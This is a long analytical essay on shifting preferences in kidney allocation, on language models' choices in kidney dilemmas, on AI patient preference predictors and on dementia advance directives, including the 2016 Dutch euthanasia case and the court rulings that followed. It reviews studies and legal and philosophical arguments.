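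The researchers then simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores. The scores only broke ties, and both versions matched about 62% of patients. With the scores, however, the top group found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom group. Almost all of the effect was on patients whose own or donor's blood type made a match difficult, because the others usually found one either way.

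Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with almost equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. Noise in the scores therefore does almost no harm if it leaves the order intact, but preference drift can reverse the order of neighbouring groups. The two closest scores in the table belong to the healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily and the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. They imply that people choose the younger patient about 60% of the time. If attitudes to alcohol hardened enough to bring that below 50%, people would favour the older patient, but the algorithm would keep favouring the younger one until somebody ran the survey again.

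The team advised against using these weights in a real exchange without consulting medical experts, patients and other interested groups. They also noted that committees often set the weights in existing exchanges ad hoc and that the formulas are often opaque, so rules made without a survey are not always transparent.

### Language models make the choice

*Who Gets the Kidney?* compared nine language models with people on dilemmas from three of these studies, including the 28 pairs above. The models usually agreed with the majority when one patient was better on every count, but they differed from people on trade-offs. One of the main differences was in the order of age and drinking, the least stable part of the human ranking. People put age ahead by a modest margin, while many of the models put drinking first. Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age and health,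 and two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

The models also disagreed about dependents. People favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. On the controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' surveys, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time. A hospital that relied on such a model might give a patient's capacity to work more influence than the public wants, whereas OPTN's lung score does not count it at all.

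The models' answers were also much more uniform. Across 14 dilemmas, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. One obvious weakness of this comparison is that the human figure reflects disagreement among many people, while each model answered the same questions 60 times. A single person with firm views would also give uniform answers. The paper argues that variation within one model's answers is the relevant measure because a hospital would query the same model repeatedly. That is a fair point about the consequences, but it does not show that models are more rigid than individual people.

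When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Training four small open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people improved their predictions. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's remaining choices to 77%, about as accurate as a simple decision tree. The trained models also began to choose the coin, but mostly when the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip it.

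The newest models in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, and several generations have followed. Current models may rank patients differently. If they do, a hospital that upgraded its model would also change its allocation policy, possibly without anyone voting for the change or noticing it.

### A model trained in 1962

If engineers had fitted a model to the Seattle committee's decisions, it would have learned positive weights for steady work, marriage and money. Deleting race from the data would not have removed racial bias, because occupation and net worth carry some of the same information. The model might well have scored highly on decisions held back from training, which would have made it well aligned by the usual measure.

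Retraining would not have helped much, because new decisions from the same committee would have produced the same weights, and if the model had replaced the committee, there would have been no new decisions to train on. The objections came from journalists, lawyers and the public, whose judgments were not in the data. Such a system could have kept applying the values of 1962 for as long as people used it, a small instance of value lock-in. Congress made the question moot for dialysis ten years later, but a hospital could have used the same model for transplants, where the shortage never ended.

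However, the seven committee members in Seattle were not a representative sample of the American public. A representative survey in 1962 might have produced different weights, and without one we can't tell how much of the later rejection came from a change in values and how much came from many people having disagreed with the committee all along. Asking again later would detect a change in values, but detecting existing disagreement would have required asking a wider group at the start. In either case, the preference to follow was the one that emerged from open argument about the criteria, because the people arguing knew how the committee chose and could consider what it was like to be turned down.

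### Why patients may want fixed weights

This doesn't mean that an allocation system should follow public opinion from month to month. People wait three to five years for a kidney on average, and they use the rules to decide whether to accept a mediocre kidney now or hold out for a better one, and whether to register at a hospital in another region. If the weights changed with every survey, a patient could lose years of accumulated priority because public opinion had shifted or because a different mix of people had answered.

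Critics of the 2025 lung amendment also had a written rule to challenge. They could show that the process was poor because they could identify the number that changed, the vote that changed it and the condition under which it would lapse. If OPTN had instead used a model that engineers retrained on recent decisions, distance might have gained the same extra weight with no vote, no dissenting committee and no expiry condition.

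Explicit rules also make it possible to repair past errors. Hospitals could credit Black patients with lost waiting time because the old formula was written down, so they could recalculate each patient's result without the race term. Retraining a model changes its future rankings but doesn't compensate people it has already ranked too low.

The strongest reply is that fixed rules can stay wrong for a long time. The race adjustment entered the equation in 1999, and the correction of waiting times did not begin until 2023. Predictability was of little benefit to the patients whom the adjustment delayed. Fixed rules also provide less certainty if hospitals depart from the official order, as they increasingly did with lungs.

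Much of this conflict disappears if OPTN measures values and changes the rules in separate steps. It could run a yearly panel like the one suggested above for AI companies, and keep the weights fixed until a scheduled vote. People already on the list could keep the credit they earned under the old rules. An AI system could simulate who would gain and lose from a proposed weight, but would have no power to adopt it.

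Patients' own choices need to be updated more often. When the Kidney Committee discussed how candidates record which kinds of kidney they would accept, one member said that people's comfort with a riskier organ may change as they spend more time on dialysis, and that they should always be able to revise their answer.

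## Treatment wishes that change with illness, and models that predict them

Unlike a dialysis patient who becomes more willing to accept a risky kidney, a patient in a coma can't tell her doctors that her wishes have changed, so they have to go by what she wanted earlier or what other people think she would want. Most people's treatment wishes stay fairly stable over months or years, but a sizeable minority of people change theirs, and people are especially bad at predicting how they would feel about living with a serious disability. Ethicists have proposed AI models that would predict an incapacitated patient's wishes. Early tests suggest that such models could match or beat relatives at predicting what people say while they can still answer. No test so far shows whether the models can predict what people would want after an illness has changed their lives.

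### When a patient can't decide

An advance directive is a document stating which treatments a person wants or refuses if they later cannot decide. Most people never write one, and a directive often fails to cover the situation that arises (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, 2025). A close relative, called a surrogate, then usually has to decide.

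In many countries the surrogate must make a substituted judgment rather than choose what they themselves would prefer or think is best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) defines a substituted judgment as the decision the patient would have made in the current circumstances if still able to decide.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She had never written a directive, and her husband is sharply at odds with her parents over what her wishes would be.

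Researchers measure how well relatives predict patients' treatment wishes by giving both groups the same hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers. In the best-known systematic review, relatives were wrong about a third of the time.

### How often wishes change

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about end-of-life treatment more than once. Of the 24 studies with usable figures, 17 found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites this review for the claim that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably. But 70% was a threshold that most of the studies passed, not an average.

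Individual studies report very different rates of change, partly because they measure different things. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) followed 5,646 older Americans who had reported whether their living will asked doctors to limit treatment. Over eight years, 700 (12%) changed their answer. More may have changed their minds, since people can do so without rewriting their living will.

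*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* covers a shorter period, the 24 weeks after frail older people fell ill. The patients rated how important six goals were to them. At least 80% gave stable ratings for each of five goals, such as being comfortable and staying independent. Only 61% did for extending life, the goal most relevant to whether to keep someone on a ventilator. The share of the group who called it important fell from 43% to 32% after 12 weeks and rose to 39% at 24 weeks, so surveying them only at the beginning and end would have missed most of the change.

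Murali, Poco and Malhotra are more pessimistic about stability than Auriemma and colleagues were. Their more recent review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (2025), combined 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions as they arise, rather than rely on recorded wishes.

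However, a patient counts as having changed "at least once" if a single answer differs, and every extra interview makes that more likely. Suppose a patient prefers comfort care and says so 90% of the time, with random exceptions. If researchers ask her twice, there is an 18% chance that her answers will differ. If they ask seven times, the most in any of these studies, the chance is 52%. That is an increase of about 7 percentage points per extra interview, the same slope that Murali and colleagues found across the 15 better studies, so noise alone could produce the slope they found.

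The length of follow-up made no difference in their analysis, which also fits noise better than steady preference drift. But they had only 15 studies and rightly call these results exploratory. The useful figure for a doctor reading a directive is how often a later answer contradicts the recorded one. For the patient in this example, each later answer has an 18% chance of doing so, however many times anyone asks her.

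### Who changes, and in which direction

Auriemma and colleagues found that the wishes of older people without a serious illness changed more than those of hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients. This is a problem for directives, since people often write them while they are well. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. People who had done advance care planning, which includes writing a directive, also had more stable wishes.

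Other studies give little support to that last finding. In three randomised trials reviewed by Murali and colleagues, planning conversations had no significant effect on whether patients later changed their preferences. One observational study found that patients with an existing plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die. People who choose to write a directive probably already have firmer views, which would explain the earlier result even if the directive itself had no effect. Murali and colleagues included only seriously ill patients, so their review doesn't test the comparison with healthier people.

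There is no single direction of change. In the studies they reviewed:

- patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home;
- patients who felt worse were more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution;
- patients who felt hopeless moved towards quality of life and away from longer life;
- patients who misunderstood their prognosis moved towards aggressive treatment.

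A model that follows all of these changes will sometimes go wrong. A patient who wants aggressive treatment because she thinks her cancer is curable may give a different answer once someone explains that it isn't. Another who stops wanting a longer life during a period of despair may feel differently a month later. Murali and colleagues mention a study that asked terminally ill patients every 12 hours about their will to live and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions.

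The evidence also comes from a narrow range of people. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a 2025 review, most studies of older people's preferences covered white participants living at home in North America or Europe.

### Adapting to illness and disability

Projection bias is people's tendency to assume that their present preferences will last when their health or mood changes. For example, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, asked emergency staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92% of people who had such an injury. Similarly, 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86% of the injured people reported one.

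The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the second figure excludes people who died or refused to take part. But this selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap.

In a study summarised in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026), most patients who were already seriously ill said that incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, or needing constant care would be no better than death. Presumably only some of them would still think so if it happened to them.

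Researchers disagree about why people who live with a disability rate life with it higher than healthy people do. One explanation is that they know more about it, while healthy people think about what they would lose and forget what would remain and how quickly they would adapt. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people record their mood repeatedly over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though the healthy participants had expected dialysis to make people much unhappier.

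Another explanation is that patients use the scale differently. A dialysis patient and a healthy person may both rate their lives 7 out of 10 while comparing themselves with different groups, the patient with other patients and the healthy person with other healthy people. Recording moods as they occur avoids errors of memory but doesn't rule out this explanation. Treatment decisions, such as whether to stay on a ventilator, are less vulnerable to the problem because they don't involve a rating scale.

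The third explanation is resignation. The philosopher Jon Elster compared preferences formed this way to that of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. On this view, a patient who comes to accept paralysis has lowered her hopes to fit her situation, and her new preference deserves less weight.

First-hand knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that drains waste into a bag, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients knew the condition first-hand but valued life with it less than current patients did. They may have misremembered it, as the title suggests, or how people value life with a condition may depend partly on whether they currently have it.

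If patients' preferences change because they know more, there is a strong case for treating the change as legitimate. If only the scale has shifted, there may be no new preference to follow. Resignation is harder to judge, because an outsider who calls a patient's contentment resignation may be making the same mistake as the emergency staff.

### Two kinds of predictor

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey a large sample of the population about hypothetical medical situations and record each person's age, sex, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes. Given an incapacitated patient's characteristics, it would estimate the probability that she would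 want a particular treatment.

Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a category. A woman's age and insurance status may predict well whether she wants tube feeding, but they are not her reasons for wanting or refusing it. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized version in 2024, the P4, which they describe as a kind of "digital psychological twin". Earp's co-authors include Rid, Wendler and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Sinnott-Armstrong, who also co-wrote the kidney studies, is developing a related method in which patients choose between concrete scenarios.

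Engineers would build the P4 by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on material by or about one patient. This could include her emails, blog posts and social media activity, the treatment decisions in her health records, and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. She could also answer questionnaires while well, or choose between treatments in a phone app. After she lost capacity, her relatives could add what they knew.

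Some of this material is more informative about medical wishes than the rest, so Earp and colleagues suggest training the model more times on a patient's health records than on, say, her shopping history. They would also leave out any material she had asked them to exclude, such as social media posts from more than a decade ago.

The model would predict which treatments she would want, how she would want others to decide for her (for example, how much say to give her family), and how strong and certain these preferences were. Earp and colleagues want surrogates and doctors to treat the result as one piece of evidence. Relatives would keep any authority the law gives them, and patients could decide in advance whether anyone may build such a model of them.

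### How accurate are they?

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested a detailed P4 prototype. The closest existing work is a set of three models that learn from survey data and don't generate text.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained these models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. One model used only demographic data, one used information that health records are likely to contain, and one added richer information about personal preferences. The models predicted whether someone would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the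 participants' partners.

That accuracy is only a few points above the two-thirds that relatives achieved in the older studies. Its value also depends on how evenly participants' answers were split. If 65% of them wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted yes would be right 65% of the time with no information about them.

Many papers on these models understate how well relatives predict patients' wishes. Earp and colleagues (2024) write that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, and *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025) puts caregivers' accuracy at 50%. A model that is right 60% of the time would beat that 50% figure but still do worse than the relatives in the systematic review.

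In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues place more hope in an experiment by Park and colleagues (2024), who used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched participants' answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Earp and colleagues argue that "something like 85% accuracy" on medical questions would be much better than most relatives manage. But the 85% in the experiment is relative to participants' own consistency, so the simulations' accuracy was lower. If people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks, a simulation that does 85% as well matches 68% of their answers, which is about what relatives achieve.

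Evidence from kidney allocation also suggests that personalizing a language model takes more than showing it examples. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, putting 20 of a person's choices in the prompt hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted about 82% of the others correctly, so the choices evidently contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it well. A P4 would rely on fine-tuning instead of examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning did help in the same study.

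### Where the time problem lies

Earp and colleagues (2026) give an example of a reason that a P4 might offer for its prediction. In 1990, a man named John wrote to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Earp and colleagues consider this relevant but not decisive evidence. However, John was healthy when he wrote it and was reacting to someone else's stroke, and the model would use it to advise doctors after he had had a stroke himself.

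A P4 is trained only on data from before the patient lost capacity, much of it from before the illness, but the decision comes afterwards. Researchers running a kidney survey can ask people again if they suspect a change of mind, but an incapacitated patient can't correct a wrong prediction. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* states that a model might predict only what a patient now thinks about a future condition, not what the future person will prefer.

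The usual accuracy tests don't detect this. They compare predictions with what competent people say about hypothetical situations, so a model that perfectly reproduced the emergency staff's mistaken expectations would score 100%.

The cost can be estimated for a yes-or-no decision. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on earlier wishes and *c* the share of patients whose wishes would since have changed. If the model's errors are unrelated to these changes, its accuracy on current wishes is

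a × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × c.

| Accuracy on earlier wishes | If 20% would have changed | If 40% would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 100% | 80% | 60% |

With 20% changed, raising the accuracy from 70% to 90% on the usual test gains only 12 points on what patients would now want.

How much this matters depends on the illness. The 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state probably has no experience of her condition to adapt to, so her earlier wishes are the natural guide. It matters much more for an unconscious patient with a spinal injury who would wake up paralysed. If doctors let him die because he had always said he couldn't live that way, they may take away a life he would have been glad to have.

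Earp and colleagues could reply that a P4 is meant to predict only the preferences a patient held when last able to decide. Defining its target this way removes part of the problem of preferences changing over time. However, substituted judgment, in the sense used in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, means choosing what the patient would decide in the present circumstances. The two aims conflict when the patient would have adapted to those circumstances. Whether the earlier or the present self should have authority is a separate dispute, and it is sharpest in dementia.

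### The proponents' replies

In reply to critics who object that a P4 would work from static data, Earp and colleagues (2026) point out that relatives also rely on "static memories" and that directives may be many years old. The comparison is fair, and the table partly supports it. As long as fewer than half of patients would have changed their minds, a method that predicts earlier wishes more accurately also predicts current ones more accurately.

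But relatives have information that a model trained beforehand lacks. They can see whether a patient with a brain injury smiles at visitors or pulls at his feeding tube. They may also remember that he once dreaded retirement and then enjoyed it. Earp and colleagues would let relatives add such information. This would help, but the prediction would then depend on the relatives' judgment, which it was supposed to improve.

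Some relatives are too ready to continue treatment, and others are too ready to stop it. But if healthy people's writings consistently undervalue life with a disability, models trained on those writings will tend to err in the same direction in every hospital that uses them.

The second reply is that a P4 could be more up to date than a relative or a directive, because engineers could include data from the patient's last weeks or months and give older data less weight, as in the training methods discussed earlier. Whether this works depends on how the patient lost capacity. Someone with heart failure may spend two years adjusting to her illness and writing about it, and her recent messages would be far better evidence of her wishes than her old ones. But a man who has a stroke on his way to work leaves nothing written after it, so discounting his old data can at most bring the model closer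 to his wishes when he was last healthy.

Recent data also have faults. Messages from the last few weeks before a patient loses capacity may reflect pain, medication or despair, and Murali and colleagues' findings suggest that such states do shift people's wishes. Health records may not contain the patient's wishes at all. In one study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, the orders for end-of-life care in the medical record matched what patients had said in only 30.2% of cases. Repeated training on these records would make the model better at predicting the recorded orders, even where they differ from the patient's wishes.

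A third reply is that a P4 would infer the patient's underlying preferences and apply them to new situations, while a directive covers only what its author foresaw. If John has always valued conversation above everything else, a model could infer what this implies for a treatment he never mentioned. But it could not infer from his writings whether he would come to value other things after losing his speech. Even thirty years of consistent statements made while healthy would be evidence only of what he valued while healthy. Earp and colleagues rightly want a P4 to report its confidence, but a confidence score calculated from how well the model fits old data would leave out this uncertainty.

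Researchers could fill part of the gap by surveying people before and after strokes or spinal injuries, then using the results to estimate how often someone like John changes his mind. Population-based predictors make this kind of estimate, and Earp and colleagues allow for a P4 built on top of population data. The critics' original complaint would then apply again, since the prediction would rest on how other people had reacted.

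Some of this can be tested. Earp and colleagues (2026) suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity and, where possible, asking them again after they recover. Researchers could train a model on what intensive care patients wrote before admission, then compare its predictions with what survivors say several months later about the treatment they received. The comparison would leave out everyone who died, and survivors have a reason to approve of the treatment that saved them. But it would measure how well a prediction based on a person's earlier life matches what they want after the illness, which the Swiss resuscitation study did not measure.

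## Dementia directives: when earlier and later wishes conflict

A patient with dementia, unlike one in a coma, often has present wishes that could conflict with her directive. She may have written while well that she would rather die than live with dementia, but then seem to enjoy her life after developing it. Doctors, judges and philosophers disagree about which attitude should count.

### Margo

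*Advance Directives* (Carter 2022) retells the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik's account of meeting Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, when he was a medical student. Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, when fully competent, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she ever developed dementia. He also imagined that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure. Dworkin concluded that her doctors should follow the directive and let her die, and he gave two arguments.

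Dworkin's first argument concerns autonomy. He argues that we respect people's choices because we respect their capacity to shape a life that fits their own character and sense of what matters. He rejects the explanation that people usually know best what is good for them, because we also let people smoke when they know it is bad for them. Margo has lost the capacity to shape her life in this way, so her present wishes don't express it. She last used it when she signed the directive, which therefore keeps its authority, an authority Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

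His second argument is about Margo's own good. People have experiential interests in things they do because they enjoy them, such as playing golf, and critical interests in what makes a life genuinely better, such as raising one's children well. Critical interests concern a life as a whole, so a person still has them after she becomes unable to think about them. Margo no longer has an opinion about hers, so her earlier opinion is the only one available. If she believed that spending her last years with dementia would spoil her life, then keeping her alive harms her, even if she enjoys her days.

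Both arguments depend on a choice that Dworkin (1986) had already described in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. We can look at a person with dementia as she is now or, as Dworkin does, as someone whose dementia is the last stage of a long life.

### Present welfare, identity and foresight

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied to Dworkin in 1995. Bae notes in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that much of her objection is aimed at his distinction between the two kinds of interest. Many people take life as it comes and have no view of its overall shape, so their directives may express fear of dementia more than any critical interest. Margo also still enjoys her life, and if her doctors withhold antibiotics, she loses all of that enjoyment for the sake of a plan that no longer means anything to her.

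Dworkin could accept the point about people without life plans and restrict his argument to those who have them. The point about Margo's enjoyment is harder for him to answer because, if it is right, critical interests should not always override experiential ones.

Dresser also questioned whether the patient is still the person who signed the directive. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory and continuing intentions, and that this connection comes in degrees. If almost nothing connects Margo with the woman who signed the directive, then in effect somebody else wrote it, and nobody may refuse lifesaving treatment for a stranger. Taken literally, this argument goes too far, because it also implies that Margo has no claim to her own pension and that the woman her children visit isn't their mother. A milder version, in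 which a directive gradually loses authority as the connection weakens, avoids those results but gives doctors no way to judge how much authority is left.

Dresser's third doubt is about foresight. Someone who signs a directive may never have discussed life with dementia with anyone who knows about it, and by the time the directive applies she can't revise it. A competent patient who refuses an operation, by contrast, can hear the risks from a surgeon and change her mind until the last moment. Carter makes a related point about how values change. At eighteen she was certain her life would be incomplete unless she could pursue a career in music. Years later she had dropped the idea, partly because she had realized that her band was bad.

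The foresight argument is strongest against directives that rest on a guess about how dementia feels. It is weaker against someone who objects to dementia for other reasons. A scientist may not want her life to end in confusion even if she is sure she would be cheerful, so learning that most patients are content would give her no reason to reconsider.

### Can people with dementia still value things?

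In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska accepts most of Dworkin's ideas but challenges one premise in each of his arguments. She denies that people with dementia have lost either the ability to generate critical interests or the capacity for autonomy.

Jaworska's case rests on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. According to Carter's summary, valuing has three marks: we think we are right to value the thing, our self-worth is tied up with it, and it matters to us even if we won't experience the result. A man who can't remember what year it is might insist on giving his share of the cake to his granddaughter. He thinks a grandfather should do this, he would be ashamed not to, and he wants her to have it even if he won't see her eat it. Jaworska holds that he can still value things even though he can't review his life as a whole. He may need other people's help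 to act on his values, but she thinks this help is compatible with autonomy.

This doesn't settle what to do about Margo. Firlik's report that she was happy is evidence of enjoyment, but her doctors would need to know whether painting also mattered to her in the stronger sense. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins describes a patient who no longer forms new values but still cares deeply about certain things. If such a patient still cares about the same things as before, her present values might even support her directive.

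Carter suggests that Dworkin could answer Jaworska by saying that only values from someone capable of critical self-reflection are genuine. If a person under a powerful hallucinogenic drug announced values that clashed with her whole character, we wouldn't hold her to them, and dementia also alters the mind. One weakness of this comparison is that the drug wears off and the person can then disown what she said, whereas Margo will not recover, so her present outlook is the only one she will have for the rest of her life.

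Carter proposes that whoever decides for a patient should work out what the patient would authentically prefer, given both her past decisions and her present settled dispositions. She adapts a test from the philosopher John Christman, who considers a value authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it. In a simple case, where a directive refuses a painless treatment that would save a contented patient's life, Carter would overrule the directive. In complicated cases, she would treat the directive as guidance that can be overridden. New preferences may pass this test too easily, since a patient who has forgotten her old values has little reason to feel alienated from new ones.

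### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dutch courts have faced a real conflict of this kind. Under a 2002 law, a doctor may end the life of a patient who asks for it and whose suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. A written request can replace an oral one if the patient can no longer express her will. The first doctor prosecuted under this law was a geriatrician who had euthanized a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's in a nursing home in The Hague in 2016.

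Buijsen's *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* describes a woman whose mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and who was determined to avoid the same. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband, but while she was "still somewhat competent". In January 2015 she changed the wording to say that she wanted euthanasia "when I consider the time right", and at her own request.

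During her last year she told her general practitioner that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home, but she never asked him to carry it out. At home she often said that she wanted to die, always adding "but not now". After she moved into the nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the written request. One doctor who saw her there found her cheerful. When the geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that things weren't that bad yet.

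The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors before going ahead. She put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her, though the family knew. The woman drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip. Later she woke and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave the rest of the drug.

| Body | Decision |
|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | The doctor broke the rules: the two dementia clauses conflicted, and she should have stopped when the patient reacted |
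| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced the reprimand to a warning |
| District Court of The Hague | The doctor acted with due care and did not have to ask about the patient's current wish |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | The District Court was right, and the central board was wrong to leave no room for interpreting the request |

The case reached the Supreme Court because its procurator general wanted guidance for future cases. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that such a ruling has no legal consequences for the parties, so the doctor's warning formally stood even though the Court set aside the decision that imposed it.

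Much of the dispute was about the words "when I consider the time right". The regional board thought they made the request too ambiguous to follow. The District Court reasoned that if the woman had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, her directive would only have announced that she would make a request later. The Supreme Court held that doctors must look for what a patient intended, using other circumstances as well as the wording. In its view, she had clearly named her move to a nursing home as the moment.

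Buijsen considers both rulings fundamentally flawed. The Court relied on twenty-year-old parliamentary documents and did not mention the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. He also points out that only a patient in a deep coma is literally unable to express her will. The geriatrician, by contrast, told the regional board that she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said she didn't want euthanasia.

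### What the rules say now

After the ruling, the regional review committees (RTE) changed four aspects of their code, as DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* reported in November 2020. Previously, clear signs that a patient didn't want to die ruled out euthanasia, even if she was no longer competent.

Under the current version, RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), the meaning of such signs depends on when they occur. If a patient who can still decide about euthanasia says or does something that contradicts her request, the doctor may take this as a withdrawal and cannot proceed. Once she has lost that ability, she can no longer withdraw the request, but what she says and does remains evidence about her condition. Clear statements or consistent behaviour at odds with the request may mean the situation she had in mind hasn't arisen.

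The doctor must try to communicate with the patient but need not ask whether she wants to live or die. She must be in the situation she described in her directive, and the doctor must also be convinced that she is suffering unbearably now. The doctor should normally consult a second independent doctor who knows the disease. If agitation seems likely, the doctor may sedate her first.

So Dutch law only partly follows Dworkin. It requires the earlier wish, but the patient's present state can prevent that wish from being carried out. A contented patient like Margo could not receive euthanasia, however clear her directive was, because she isn't suffering. Different rules apply to refusing antibiotics.

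One remark can bear on both a patient's wishes and her suffering. When the woman in The Hague said that things weren't that bad yet, she may have been declining euthanasia, which no longer counts as a withdrawal under the current code, or reporting how much she suffered, which counts a great deal. A doctor has to decide which she meant, usually without being able to ask a useful follow-up question.

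Such cases are rare. Buijsen counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, of which 14 relied on a written directive. RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025* records 499 dementia cases among 10,341 notifications. The patient was still competent to request euthanasia in all but seven of the 499.

Belgium is stricter. According to De Standaard's *Aantal mensen dat voor euthanasie kiest stijgt nog door vergrijzing* (2026), a written directive requesting euthanasia applies only to coma, and people with dementia can get euthanasia only while they are still competent. Campaigners for a wider law say that this makes people ask too early. De Standaard's opinion piece *Wie de euthanasie arts elke beoordeling van het lijden ontneemt* (2026) opposes the change because the present person differs from the one who wrote the directive. But the campaigners' point should trouble anyone who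 wants to protect contented patients, because a woman who can't rely on a doctor to act on her wishes later may choose to die while she still enjoys her life.

### Whose preference counts

One answer is to give authority to the earlier, considered wish, as Dworkin does. This lets people plan for a time when they can't decide for themselves. But the earlier wish isn't always a clear instruction. The last version of the Dutch patient's directive left the timing to her, so following it literally might have meant waiting for a request that she never made.

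Another answer is to follow the present wish. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that patients with dementia keep some right to make their own choices because of the sense of liberty this gives them. But a present wish can conflict with present welfare, as when a frightened patient pushes away the nurse bringing her pain relief. Dresser's argument concerns welfare, so it would allow the nurse to persist, while a strict rule of following present wishes would not.

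A third possibility is to ask what the person would endorse on reflection, as Carter does. The answer depends on which Margo we imagine reflecting. If someone had shown the healthy Margo a film of her later self painting happily, she might have torn up her directive, or she might have been appalled. The present Margo can't weigh her life this way, so whoever decides for her must choose how much of her new outlook to include in that imagined reflection. Anyone building a preference predictor for such a patient faces the same choice.

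### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise that he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution. A rational choice maximises a weighted sum of how much the person's past, present and expected future selves value each outcome. For Margo, this means calculating

value of treating her = (past weight × past value) + (present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value),

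where each value is how much better or worse that self considers treatment than no treatment. The weights add up to 1, and doctors should treat her if the total is above zero. The numbers here are invented.

| | Past Margo | Present Margo | Margo in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of treatment | −60 | +50 | +30 | |
| Weights that favour the past | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −9: don't treat |
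| Weights that favour the present and future | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +11: treat |

Each self holds the same view in both rows, but the weights differ. If the present and future selves share the remaining weight equally, the verdict flips when the past self's weight passes 40%.

The result also depends on the units. With the lower set of weights, doubling the strength of the past self's objection to −120 changes the result from +11 to −7. The method therefore requires measuring a healthy woman's horror of dementia and a dementia patient's pleasure in painting on the same scale, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that.

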